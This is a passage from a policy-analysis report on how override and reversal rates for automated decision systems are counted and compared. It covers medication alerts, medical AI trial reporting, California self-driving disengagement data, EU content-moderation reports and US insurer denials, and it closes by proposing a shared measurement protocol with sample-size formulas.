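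An alert can also be correct but irrelevant to the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most alerts in a customised system had appropriate content, but many did not matter for the patient concerned. If reviewers judged only whether an alert was correct, the protocol would count a sensible dismissal of such an alert as a mistake.

It is harder still to establish whether inappropriate overrides hurt patients. In three early studies, adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts, but the drug might have caused some of these even if the doctor had prescribed it correctly. Poly and colleagues list five studies as showing that inappropriate overrides increased adverse drug events. One is a 2002 study of allergy alerts, but the 2006 review reports that none of the overrides in that study led to a preventable adverse event. The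 two reviews cannot both be right, so the count of five should be treated with caution.

### Comparing six children's health systems

To study *alert fatigue*, in which too many unhelpful alerts lead doctors to ignore useful ones, researchers need a common way to count alerts across hospitals. In *Alert burden in pediatric hospitals*, Orenstein and colleagues (2021) tried four measures at six American children's health systems. They counted only alerts that interrupted the user, using 2016 to 2019 data from the databases behind each system's electronic records.

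| Alerts per | Lowest system | Highest system | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient encounter | 0.06 | 0.76 | About 13 |
| Inpatient-day | 0.22 | 1.06 | About 5 |
| 100 orders | 0.98 | 17.42 | About 18 |
| Clinician-day | 0.08 | 3.34 | About 42 |

A clinician-day is any calendar day on which a clinician has at least one entry in the system's log. A clinician who logs in for two minutes to check a result therefore adds as much to the denominator as one who prescribes for ten hours.

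The six systems ranked in a similar order on all four measures, so a regulator could use any of the measures to find the system with the heaviest burden. But the size of the differences between systems depended heavily on the measure, as did comparisons within a system. Suppose an emergency doctor sees 20 patients in a day and gets 4 alerts, while a ward doctor sees 5 patients and gets 2. The ward doctor gets twice as many alerts per patient (0.4 against 0.2) but half as many per day. A hospital trying to reduce interruptions would start with the emergency doctor, while one worried about overcautious rules might start with the ward doctor.

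Custom alerts made up the largest share of the burden in all six systems. Two hospitals that buy the same software may therefore show their doctors very different alerts, which may cause their override rates to differ.

The study counted alerts, not overrides, so it cannot show which system's doctors responded best. It contributed a set of denominators that six organisations could calculate from existing logs, and the researchers published their data. The measures do not seem to have become a standard. Five years later, *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) still describes the burden of interruptive alerts as difficult to quantify and the best number as unknown. It cites a health system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of staff time, or just under five seconds each, which is enough time to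 recognise and dismiss a familiar alert but not to look up the patient's last blood test.

### What trials of medical AI should report

Unlike a drug alert, an AI system that reads scans can give an output for every patient, including healthy ones. Doctors can therefore depart from its output in either direction, by finding a disease it missed or rejecting one it reported. This makes override rates for drug alerts a poor guide to what doctors will do with such a system. Laboratory studies like the heart-sound trial with 48 participants measure these departures precisely, but hospitals also need figures from real patients.

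The main guideline for early studies with real patients is DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set out in *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*. It covers small studies in which the AI's advice can affect a patient's care. After two rounds of surveys, a panel of 16 voted on each item, which needed 80% support to be included. The final checklist has 17 AI-specific items and 10 that would suit most medical studies.

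Item 12, "human-computer agreement", covers overrides directly. Under it, researchers should report how far users agreed with the system, any departures from its recommendations and the reasons for them, and whether users changed their minds because of its advice. Researchers should also explain who made the final decision and how (item 5b), and report how many times users used the system and whether they used it as intended (item 10a). They should give the system's version, any changes made to it during the study, and any significant errors. The guideline leaves out users' trust in the AI because there is no commonly accepted way to measure it, according to *New reporting guidelines for healthcare AIs released*.

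Compliance seems poor so far, though the evidence is limited. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* (Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of AI for diagnosing glaucoma, an eye disease. On average, the studies reported 84.7% of the general items but only 30.3% of those specific to AI. Some studies reported on agreement between users and the system, but none reported how often users had used it, so readers could not have calculated an override rate even from a paper that described every override.

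These results do not show that researchers ignored the guideline. Many of the papers came out before it did, and none cited it. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues also treated patients' informed consent as a sign that a study was an early clinical evaluation. Some of the papers seem to have tested software on eye scans without showing its advice to a clinician, so they would have had no overrides to report.

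A separate guideline, CONSORT-AI, covers randomised trials. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (2026) compared 74 trial reports with it and found one item that none of them covered. Reporting did not differ by year of publication on any item, so there is no sign yet of improvement, although trials of generative AI have a short history.

Even with better compliance, trials would be hard to compare because DECIDE-AI sets no formula for agreement. Suppose doctors in a trial diagnose each of 200 scans before seeing the AI's diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differs from the AI's in 40 cases. They switch to the AI's answer in 25 of these and keep their own in 15. The researchers could report that doctors overrode the AI in 7.5% of cases (15 of 200) or in 37.5% (15 of 40). Either figure could satisfy item 12 if the paper also described the overrides, the reasons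 for them and the changes of mind.

A reporting rule can still make a paper more useful. It prompts researchers to collect doctors' reasons for overriding while the doctors still remember them, and lets editors and readers notice when a paper leaves overrides out.

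## Public reporting of overrides and reversals by companies

Guidelines for hospitals and detention agencies can only recommend that organisations count overrides, but some regulators require companies to publish similar figures. Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report how often a person takes over. The European Union requires online platforms to report how often their automated moderation makes mistakes and how many decisions they reverse after complaints. In 2026, American health insurers had to start publishing figures on denied treatment requests and overturned denials. Only the Californian figures come close to counting overrides, because the other two regimes mainly cover decisions reversed on appeal, which depend on someone complaining.

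### California's disengagement reports

The former rule, in the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, defined a *disengagement* as a deactivation of the self-driving mode when a failure of the technology was detected or when safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For driverless cars, the second condition was that the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required the deactivation. Every company with a testing permit had to file an annual report giving the type of road, the cause and who initiated each disengagement, along with the miles each car drove itself each month.

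A disengagement of a self-driving car counts as an override only when a person initiates it, because when the car hands back control, nobody has rejected its decision. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024), a study for the US Department of Transportation, found that drivers initiated an average of 86% of disengagements in 2022 and 2023.

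Companies and campaigners often turn the reports into a single figure:

miles per disengagement = miles driven in self-driving mode ÷ reported disengagements

The following figures cover December 2024 to November 2025 and come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a summary of California's data by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
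|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro's cars averaged 646 miles between disengagements, which does not support the group's headline claim that they could not drive 700 miles unaided. If the disengagements occurred at random, about a third of the stretches between them would have been longer than 700 miles.

The reports also leave out simulations, testing on private roads or in other states, and cars operating under a deployment permit, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' press release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Deployment is the stage after testing, so a company that moved its easiest routes from testing to deployment could see its miles per disengagement fall, even if its software had not changed.

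In the previous reporting year, companies drove 4,498,066 test miles, of which 552,895 (12%) were driverless, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). A driverless car can still disengage, but it has no driver to take over out of caution. Companies with more driverless miles may report fewer disengagements for this reason alone.

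### Why the companies' figures did not compare

The DMV warned that the reports were "not designed for comparative analysis across companies". One reason is that the companies chose where to test. Every mile counts the same, but a mile on an empty highway gives a driver far fewer reasons to take over than a mile past parked delivery vans.

Companies also had to judge which takeovers to report. For example, if a cyclist wobbles near the car and the driver brakes, the company has to decide whether safe operation required the driver to act, since the car might have slowed down by itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* reports that some manufacturers leave out takeovers they consider unnecessary.

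*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses "disengagement" for any deactivation of the self-driving mode and notes that some Californian rules define it more narrowly. But the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new rules describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. That description is broader than the old rule's wording, so companies could reasonably have disagreed about what to report.

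A few such judgements could change the ranking. If Zoox had reported 43 more takeovers, or one more for every 28,000 miles, its figure would have matched Waymo's. The totals give no sign that Zoox left any out, but readers can't rule out that the gap comes from different reporting practices. Reporting practices would have to differ enormously to explain Nuro's much lower figure, though its choice of roads might also have contributed.

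The descriptions of each event seldom help explain why it happened. The DMV gave companies no list of causes to choose from, and Khan and colleagues found distinct descriptions in only 4% of the reports for 2022 and 2023. They also cite an earlier study of 159,840 disengagements between 2014 and 2018. Two companies had filed about 147,000 of these, or 92%, and gave "operator takeover" as the cause whenever a person had intervened, so the researchers had to exclude those disengagements from their analysis. The overall rate for those years, 4.35 disengagements per 100 miles, therefore mostly reflects those two companies' reports.

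Trends within one company are somewhat more informative. *Could Disengagement Reports Indicate Evolution of Autonomous Vehicles?* (2025) found that reported disengagements fell while the distance driven rose, which may mean the technology improved. But the number of disengagements can also change if a company changes the roads it drives on, its instructions to drivers or, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out, the threshold at which the car hands back control. Nuro's miles per disengagement fell from 2,044 to 646 in a year, perhaps because its software got worse or because the company moved to harder streets.

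Even a perfectly consistent count would not measure safety directly. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that data collected to monitor companies cannot rank them unless the event, the exposure, the driving conditions and the method of recording all match the claim. Crashes are more closely related to safety, but severe ones are so rare that showing a difference between systems takes hundreds of millions of miles. Companies drove only about 9 million test miles in California in the latest reporting year, which helps explain the appeal of counting a more frequent event, such as a takeover.

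For its 2020 paper, Waymo simulated what would have happened in each takeover if the driver had not intervened, and published the cases in which the car would have touched something or someone. This is a sensible way to judge whether an override was necessary, but the result depends on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted, and outsiders would need Waymo's data to check it.

### What replaced the disengagement reports

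California's new rules took effect on 28 April 2026, with monthly reports due to begin on 26 August, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The DMV dropped disengagement reports after the industry opposed a plan to expand them. Besides crashes and miles driven, companies must now report three kinds of event during testing, which California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines:

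- A *system failure* is a malfunction that prevents the car from reliably doing its part of the driving. Companies must report every case in which a test driver took over in response to one.
- A *vehicle immobilisation* concerns a driverless car that stops and needs someone to move it. The company must report how long it stood there and how it was moved.
- A *braking event* is a drop in speed of at least 3 metres per second (about 7 mph), with deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second. It counts only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more.

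The new reports should be more consistent. For each system failure, companies must choose the cause from set categories and give the time and place. They must report the failure even if a simulation predicts that the car would have avoided a crash. Some reporting now also covers cars that have moved from testing to deployment.

Companies still have to decide what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a car's sensors and computers all work, but its software wrongly predicts that a pedestrian will wait at the kerb. The definition includes cases of "degraded" performance, but a company might argue that the software worked as designed and merely made a bad prediction. This could affect many reports, since Khan and colleagues attributed 24% of disengagements with a known cause in 2022 and 2023 to prediction, more than to any other category.

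Braking events leave less room for judgement because they have a physical threshold, but companies must report their total miles, not their miles on the faster roads where these events count. Suppose two companies each drive a million miles and brake hard once every 10,000 miles on faster roads. The first does 80% of its driving on those roads and reports 80 events, while the second does 20% and reports 20. Dividing total miles by events gives 12,500 miles per event for the first and 50,000 for the second, although their cars brake hard equally often on those roads.

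The DMV says that disengagement reports gave no meaningful insight into safety, partly because they included precautionary takeovers. But those takeovers are useful evidence for studying human oversight because they show when people choose to override a working system. Researchers will learn less from the new data about how people supervise the cars, though they may learn more about the cars themselves.

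### Automated moderation under the Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services such as social networks and marketplaces to publish a report on content moderation at least once a year, with an exemption for most small companies. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report twice a year. The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2835 introduced common templates for these reports. Platforms had to start collecting data for the templates in July 2025, for reports due in early 2026.

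Platforms must report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation, and the largest must break these down by official EU language. Platforms must also report how many complaints they received through their own complaint systems and how many decisions they reversed as a result.

Neither figure is an override rate. When software removes a post by itself, no reviewer has a chance to disagree, and a reversal happens only after a complaint. The reversal total can also include reversals of decisions that people made, and cases where someone reported a post, the platform left it up, and the person successfully objected.

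The Act does not specify a denominator for the error rate. Suppose a system scans 100 million posts and removes 1 million, of which 50,000 were acceptable. The wrongful removals are 5% of the posts removed but 0.05% of the posts scanned. Neither percentage counts harmful posts that the system missed. Two platforms using the same template can therefore report error rates that differ a hundredfold because they chose different denominators.

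Reversals are no easier to compare than overrides. Suppose two platforms have equally accurate software and decide every complaint correctly, but Platform A puts a complaint button beside every removal notice, while Platform B makes users find and complete a long form. Platform A will probably reverse more removals because more of its users will complain.

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
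| Automated removals | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Complaints | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Removals reversed | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| Reversals as a share of complaints | 20% | 80% |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 2% | 0.4% |

On both platforms, 5% of removals were mistakes. Platform B still looks four times worse than the other platform if we divide reversals by complaints, and five times better if we divide them by removals. This is because its complaint form discouraged most people with a good case and nearly everyone with a bad one.

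The published figures are more useful for examining one platform than for comparing several. If a platform checks random samples in every language the same way and finds an error rate of 3% in German but 12% in Maltese, it has good reason to look for a weakness in its Maltese moderation. A sudden rise in reversals is also worth investigating, though a more visible complaint button could cause it as easily as worse software.

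### Prior authorisation by American health insurers

Many American insurers require *prior authorisation*, which means a doctor must get the insurer's approval before it will pay for certain treatments. A 2024 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, requires some insurers to publish figures on these requests every year. The rule covers private Medicare plans, Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. It does not cover most employer-provided insurance or requests for drugs. The first figures, for 2025, were due by 31 March 2026.

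Insurers must publish the percentages of standard requests that they approved, denied, and approved after an appeal. They must publish separate approval and denial rates for urgent requests. The rates combine all treatments that need authorisation, so an insurer that requires authorisation for many routine scans may have a low denial rate simply because it approves nearly all of them.

The denial and reversal rates that insurers report include decisions that people made without any automation. An insurer doesn't have to separate denials recommended by software from those that originated with a nurse or doctor, or report how often staff rejected the software's recommendation. Readers therefore can't infer faulty software from a high denial rate, or careful review by staff from a low reversal rate.

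Appeals also reveal only some of the mistakes. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 standard requests and denies 1,000, of which 300 should have been approved. Sixty of the 300 patients appeal and win. Another 40 patients, whose denials were correct, appeal and lose. The same 60 reversals can produce three very different percentages:

- 0.6% of all requests (60 ÷ 10,000)
- 6% of denials (60 ÷ 1,000)
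- 60% of appeals (60 ÷ 100)

None of these is the share of denials that were wrong, which is 30%. The second figure is too low because four in five wrongly denied patients never appealed. The third is too high because patients with a good case were more likely to appeal. If appeals overturn only wrong denials, the relationship is:

reversals ÷ denials = share of denials that were wrong × share of wrongly denied patients who appealed × share of their appeals that succeeded

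The insurer therefore reverses 6% of its denials (30% × 20% × 100%). If another insurer made identical decisions but 60% of its wrongly denied patients appealed, instead of 20%, it would reverse 18% of its denials. It would look three times as inaccurate, although the only difference was that more patients appealed.

Patients may not appeal because they are too ill, do not know that they can, or decide to pay for the treatment themselves. A doctor's office with staff who handle insurance paperwork will probably appeal more often than one without such staff. An insurer that used appeals to find its mistakes might therefore correct the rules that affect well-supported patients and leave equally bad rules in place for everyone else.

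Reversals can also overstate errors. An insurer may correctly deny a treatment on the evidence it has, then reverse the denial because a doctor's letter sent with the appeal justifies the treatment. Random rechecks like those in the benefits example would avoid both problems if they used only the evidence available when the original decision was made.

### How publication can change behaviour

Publishing a figure gives companies a reason to improve it, whether or not they improve the decisions behind it. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports that Kyle Vogt, co-founder and then chief technology officer of the self-driving car company Cruise, argued that California's reports led companies to test and demonstrate their cars in easier places. He also said that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users. Vogt was not a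 neutral witness, since Cruise had to publish these figures, but the incentive he described is real.

Such a figure can be useful to a company. Waymo (2019) publicised its 2018 rate of one disengagement per 11,017 miles and said the reports helped the state understand how well a self-driving car was doing its job. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* reports that Waymo later argued the metric "does not provide relevant insights" into its technology. The later view is better supported, but the earlier announcement gave competitors a reason to care about the number.

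The pressure to avoid disengagements could be strongest at companies that have few of them. One fewer disengagement would have raised Zoox's miles per disengagement by about 5%, but Waymo's by only 0.6%. If managers used this measure to praise drivers for long stretches without a takeover, it would be dangerous, because a driver who saw the car drifting towards a cyclist might wait a moment longer before braking. There is no evidence here that this happened at either company.

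Platforms and insurers can also lower the figures they report. A platform can reduce its reversals by hiding its complaint form. An insurer can lower its formal denial rate by persuading doctors to withdraw requests it intends to deny, but this leaves the patients without treatment. It could also lower the rate by telephoning doctors for missing evidence before deciding, which would help patients.

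California's new braking measure might affect how engineers design the cars. A company could reduce its count by making its cars brake earlier and more gently, which would be an improvement, or by limiting braking to just under 5 metres per second squared even when the cars ought to brake harder. The DMV could look for an unusual number of stops just below the threshold, but companies only have to report stops above it.

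## What a common protocol would specify

Sites can compare their override figures only if they count and test the same way. They would need a *shared protocol*, a published set of definitions, data fields, procedures and analyses that they all follow. Regulators and standards bodies now recommend measuring human oversight, but they leave most of these details to each organisation.

### What regulators recommend

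The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, published in May 2026, is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions. Institutions that follow it would track indicators such as the error detection rate and the override frequency, record and analyse every override, and audit a sample of their decision logs. They would also regularly plant errors, which the EDPS calls "anomalies", and measure how accurately and quickly staff respond. For high-stakes decisions, they would have more than one person check the case independently and record how often the reviewers disagree.

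The EDPS gives no formulas for these measures, so two institutions could follow its checklist and still calculate them differently. One could divide its overrides by all outputs, and the other by only the outputs its staff opened. One could measure error detection with planted errors, and the other with mistakes found on appeal. The EDPS says the checklist is not designed as a formal test of compliance.

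A protocol should set the number of wrong outputs a site needs to find, rather than a fixed percentage of the logs to recheck. The EDPS suggests a defined sample rate and gives 10% as an example. At that rate, auditors in the benefits office with 1,000 recommended refusals, of which 15% were wrong, would recheck 100 files and find about 15 errors. If officials had caught about half of them, the detection rate would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way, which is too wide to be useful. An agency with 100,000 refusals and the same error share would recheck 10,000 files and find about 1,500 errors. Its margin would be about 2.5 points, but it would have checked more files than it needed to.

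The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is badly designed and should not be in use. This is sound advice only if people intervene because the system is often wrong, rather than because they are too suspicious of it.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, treats override counts as a starting point for investigation. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), suggests tracking how often reviewers reject an output, along with complaints, objections and requests for human intervention. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation introduces misleading data or outputs to see whether reviewers notice. The authority announced its finished guidance that July in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025).

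Detecting misleading data and detecting misleading outputs take different skills, so a protocol should require teams to report the two detection rates separately. If a benefits office plants a false income figure and the software correctly calculates a refusal from it, the official can catch the error only by checking the figure against other evidence. If the figure is right but the recommendation does not follow from it, the official needs to know the benefit rules.

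Both regulators also recommend having staff decide some cases without the software, which would give an office a baseline. Part of the Dutch advice on training reviewers comes from a 2020 draft by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, so regulators already use guidance from other countries.

### Standards in preparation

European standards bodies are drafting a more formal document to support the AI Act. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, is the draft of the framework's third part, prEN 18229-3, on human oversight. DIN published it on 7 August 2026, with comments due by 7 October. The draft has separate clauses on the three actions that Article 14 lists (disregarding, overriding and reversing an output) and another on reviewing decisions afterwards. A clause on testing for automation bias is less than a page long, so it is unlikely to contain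 a full test procedure.

According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page by the British standards body BSI, the standard will apply to any sector. But it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. A software company can build an override button and test it with volunteers, but only the benefits office that uses the software can find out how often its officials use the button and whether they are right to.

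An international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers all types of organisation but offers only guidance. Comments on the draft closed in February 2026. Two other drafts deal with AI system logs. CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) is the first part of the European series, and DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) is a version of another international draft.

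A standard that described one test in detail could soon be out of date. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) propose that the Act's harmonised standards, the technical standards meant to help companies comply with it, should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and preferably to research on how people work with AI in general. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names, although others may do more harm in some offices. The Act requires only that providers enable reviewers to remain aware of the bias, and awareness may not reduce it. This duty falls on the company that supplies the system, but the bias appears in the organisation that uses it, and Laux and Ruschemeier want both to be accountable.

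They also explain that regulators would struggle to enforce the duty, because proving that automation bias led a reviewer astray requires knowing what the right decision was. In one of their examples, the provider of a recruitment tool considers its selections fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. This fails the provider's test, but the employer might still consider it fair, and EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on such ratios. A reviewer who approved the selection therefore missed an error by the provider's standard, but perhaps not by the employer's or the law's. A protocol must specify whose standard determines whether an output is wrong.

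Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that lawmakers or standards bodies would require such costly tests for every high-risk system. Their alternative is a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists have verified. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a similar choice between simple checklists, which may not work, and empirical tests, which take a lot of resources.

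Referring to current research would help keep a standard from locking in a bad test, but it would not make results comparable. For example, two offices could cite conflicting studies to support opposite rules on whether reviewers should form their own view before seeing the automated decision.

### Describing the oversight first

Before comparing figures, readers need to know who was overseeing what. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a template for describing this. An organisation first describes the task, the AI system, the people who use it and the setting they work in. It then describes the people who oversee that work, their tools and authority, and how they monitor, assess risks, decide and intervene.

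The researchers tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles revealed a weakness that an override rate would not have shown. Two people were formally responsible for oversight, so each might leave a problem to the other.

They also distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which someone looks at many cases and changes the system or how people use it. Suppose a hospital committee notices that a diagnostic tool works badly for children and stops using it for them. Radiologists will then have fewer errors to correct, and the override rate will fall because oversight has worked. A protocol should record such restrictions so that nobody attributes the fall to carelessness.

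Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They accept that how to evaluate this is still an open question, and the template contains no formula for it. Teams could use the template to establish that two sites had similar arrangements and were worth comparing, but they would need other measures to determine which did better.

### The Commission's experiment in Italy and Germany

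The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has come closer to a common test for different countries. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking, 708 in Germany and 703 in Italy.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding sets of four numbers, then decided how much of a sum of money to return to a lender. The researchers used the results to train AI models that predicted which applicants would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.

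In the summer of 2023, each professional took the role of an employer or a lender and chose between two applicants 12 times. AI advice came from a fair model for 474 of them and from a generic model for 477, while the other 460 had none. Each professional's pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals were equally likely to follow the fair and generic models, even though the researchers had warned those with a generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Their oversight did not prevent the generic models' discrimination. The fair models reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, perhaps because German professionals tended to prefer German applicants and Italian professionals tended to prefer Italian ones. In later interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to override. EU Policy Lab (2025),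 summarising the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

Much of this design would suit a shared protocol. Professionals in both countries did the same task under the same payment rules, with 111 to 124 people in each combination of country, profession and type of advice. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and published their data and code. They also avoided selective labels, because every applicant had already done the task, whether or not a professional later chose them.

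However, a single team ran the experiment in both countries, so it does not show whether separate agencies would apply the same definitions consistently. The professionals chose between two people, whereas most officials accept or reject a recommendation about one person. The fair models were also less accurate than the generic ones (about 85% against 91% to 92% in the researchers' checks), so the two kinds of advice differed in more than fairness. Nobody lost a real job or loan because of the decisions.

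### The parts of a protocol

A protocol for real decisions would need nine parts. Each has some precedent, but usually in only one sector or organisation. The last column lists proposals that go beyond these precedents.

| Part | Closest precedent | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Event definition | Indiana's rules for pretrial overrides | One core rule for several sectors |
| Data dictionary | The ECB's reporting form; draft logging standards | Common fields for what the reviewer did |
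| Mandatory denominators | The ECB's form; the alert study at six children's health systems | Published counts for each type of output |
| Common planted errors | The Commission's shared task; Anthropic's test | A set of errors for separate agencies |
| Blind adjudication | Chart reviews of drug alerts | The same trial files for every site's experts |
| Strata | The bail studies; Nebraska's district figures | Case types that all sites agree on |
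| Analysis fixed in advance | The Commission's registered hypotheses | One analysis plan for all sites |
| Pooling across sites | The meta-analysis of 106 experiments | Pooling of routine results from agencies |
| Version control | The EDPS's advice on system updates | A period of counting under old and new rules |

Staff should record what the software recommended and what the office finally did, and analysts should then apply a published rule to determine which cases are overrides. This lets analysts classify every case in the same way and reclassify old cases when the rule changes. If officials instead ticked a box marked "override", each might apply a slightly different definition. The core rule could count any difference between the first output the official saw and the decision that took effect. Corrected inputs, transfers and expired cases would have their own codes. If the software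 recommended refusing a €400 claim and the office paid €20, the case would count as an override, but the log would contain the amounts, so anyone who considered €20 trivial could recount with a higher threshold.

A *data dictionary* lists every field with its meaning, format and permitted values. "Decision date" needs an entry because it could mean the day an official clicked a button, a supervisor approved the decision or the letter went out. The dictionary should also distinguish a required reason that is missing from a reason the rules did not require. The draft logging standards could help with fields for the software's actions. But an office may keep its final decisions in a separate payment system, so the protocol also needs a case number that links the software's log to those decisions.

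Sites should publish counts and let readers calculate the rates. For each type of recommendation, they would publish at least the number of outputs, the number that staff opened and the number they overrode. An office whose software recommends only refusals and grants would publish six numbers. If it also rechecked a sample, it would add eight more, counting the caught errors, missed errors, false overrides and correct acceptances for each type. It should also state the sample's size and how it chose the cases.

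### Common errors and common experts

Agencies in different countries can plant the same kinds of error, though not identical ones, because their forms and rules differ. One kind might involve an employer who keeps reporting wages after a job has ended. Each agency would write this into its own paperwork, with the contradictory evidence in a similar place. Local experts would confirm that the recommendation was wrong under local law. The set should also contain correct recommendations, to measure false overrides.

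Translation could still make an error easier or harder to notice, and detection rates in the coding experiment described earlier depended heavily on how hard the errors were to notice. Each agency should first try its versions on a few staff who will not take the real test. It should also add errors that its own software often makes, and report the results for these separately from the results for the common set.

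For real cases, sites could use the blind panels described earlier, with two experts per file. But the hospital studies showed that agreement within one team is not enough, so every site's experts should also judge the same trial files.

Suppose two panels review the same 100 benefit refusals, 12 of which officials overrode. Panel A considers 15 refusals wrong, and the officials overrode 9 of these. Panel B considers 25 wrong, and the officials overrode 10 of these. The error detection rate is therefore 60% according to Panel A and 40% according to Panel B. If each panel had assessed only its own office, a reader might attribute this gap to the officials. The sites should settle such disagreements between panels before they publish detection rates, or report them if the laws they apply differ.

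### Fixing the analysis and the version

Before they collect results, sites should agree on their strata (types of case). They should define these by facts such as whether a claimant is self-employed, rather than by a tool's own risk levels. The analysis plan should also name the main measure, the mix of cases that all sites will use to standardise rates, and the rules for excluding data. Without exclusion rules set in advance, a site could drop its busiest month because the results were disappointing.

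The software, the local rules and the protocol itself can all change while sites are collecting figures. The EDPS advises institutions to reassess their oversight arrangements whenever they update a system, because the new version may make earlier training obsolete. Every published figure should therefore be labelled with the version of all three.

References to standards can go out of date within months. In December 2025, the Spanish AI supervisor AESIA (2025) published interim guidance on human oversight that directed readers to prEN 18229-1, then a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight. By May 2026, the draft with that number was titled "Logging", and human oversight later appeared as Part 3. When a protocol changes a definition, sites should calculate their figures under both versions for a year, so that readers can tell a change in behaviour from the effect of the new definition.

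### How many planted errors a site needs

The precision of a detection rate depends mainly on the number of wrong outputs in the test:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

Here *p* is the detection rate and *n* is the number of planted errors, and the formula gives the usual 95% margin of error. If reviewers catch half of 50 planted errors, the margin is about 14 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. With 400 planted errors, the margin is about 5 points.

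Comparing two sites takes more. Suppose the true detection rate is 50% at one site and 60% at the other, and the sites want an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Each site needs roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

This gives 385, and a slightly more exact calculation gives 388, so a protocol could sensibly require about 390 planted errors per site. To distinguish 50% from 55%, each site would need nearly 1,600. Fifty errors per site could reveal a site with serious problems, but would be too few to meaningfully rank sites with similar results.

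These formulas assume that every result is independent, but repeated tests of the same reviewer are not. A careful official tends to catch several errors, and a hurried one tends to miss several. If each reviewer faces *m* planted errors, analysts can divide the total by a *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

*r* measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different reviewers, and 1 if each reviewer catches either every error or none. If *r* is 0.1 and 20 reviewers each face 20 planted errors, the design effect is 2.9, so the 400 results give only as much precision as about 138 independent ones. The margin of error rises from 5 points to about 8. If 100 reviewers each face four errors, the 400 results are equivalent to about 308 independent ones, and the margin is below 6 points. Sites should therefore test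 as many reviewers as they can, a few times each.

Using the same few errors for everyone creates a similar problem. If 400 officials all review the same misread payslip, the office will learn precisely how often they catch that mistake but very little about how often they catch others.

A site also needs enough correct outputs to measure the false override rate. With 400 correct outputs and a false override rate of 3%, the margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. That margin matters because most outputs are usually correct, so a rise from 3% to 5% could add many wrong decisions.

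Small sites could pool their results. If eight offices each plant 50 errors, their combined detection rate has a margin of about 5 points, before any allowance for repeated tests, while each office's own rate still has one of about 14. Analysts can improve the individual estimates by moving each of them towards the average for all sites:

adjusted rate = w × the site's own rate + (1 − w) × the average rate

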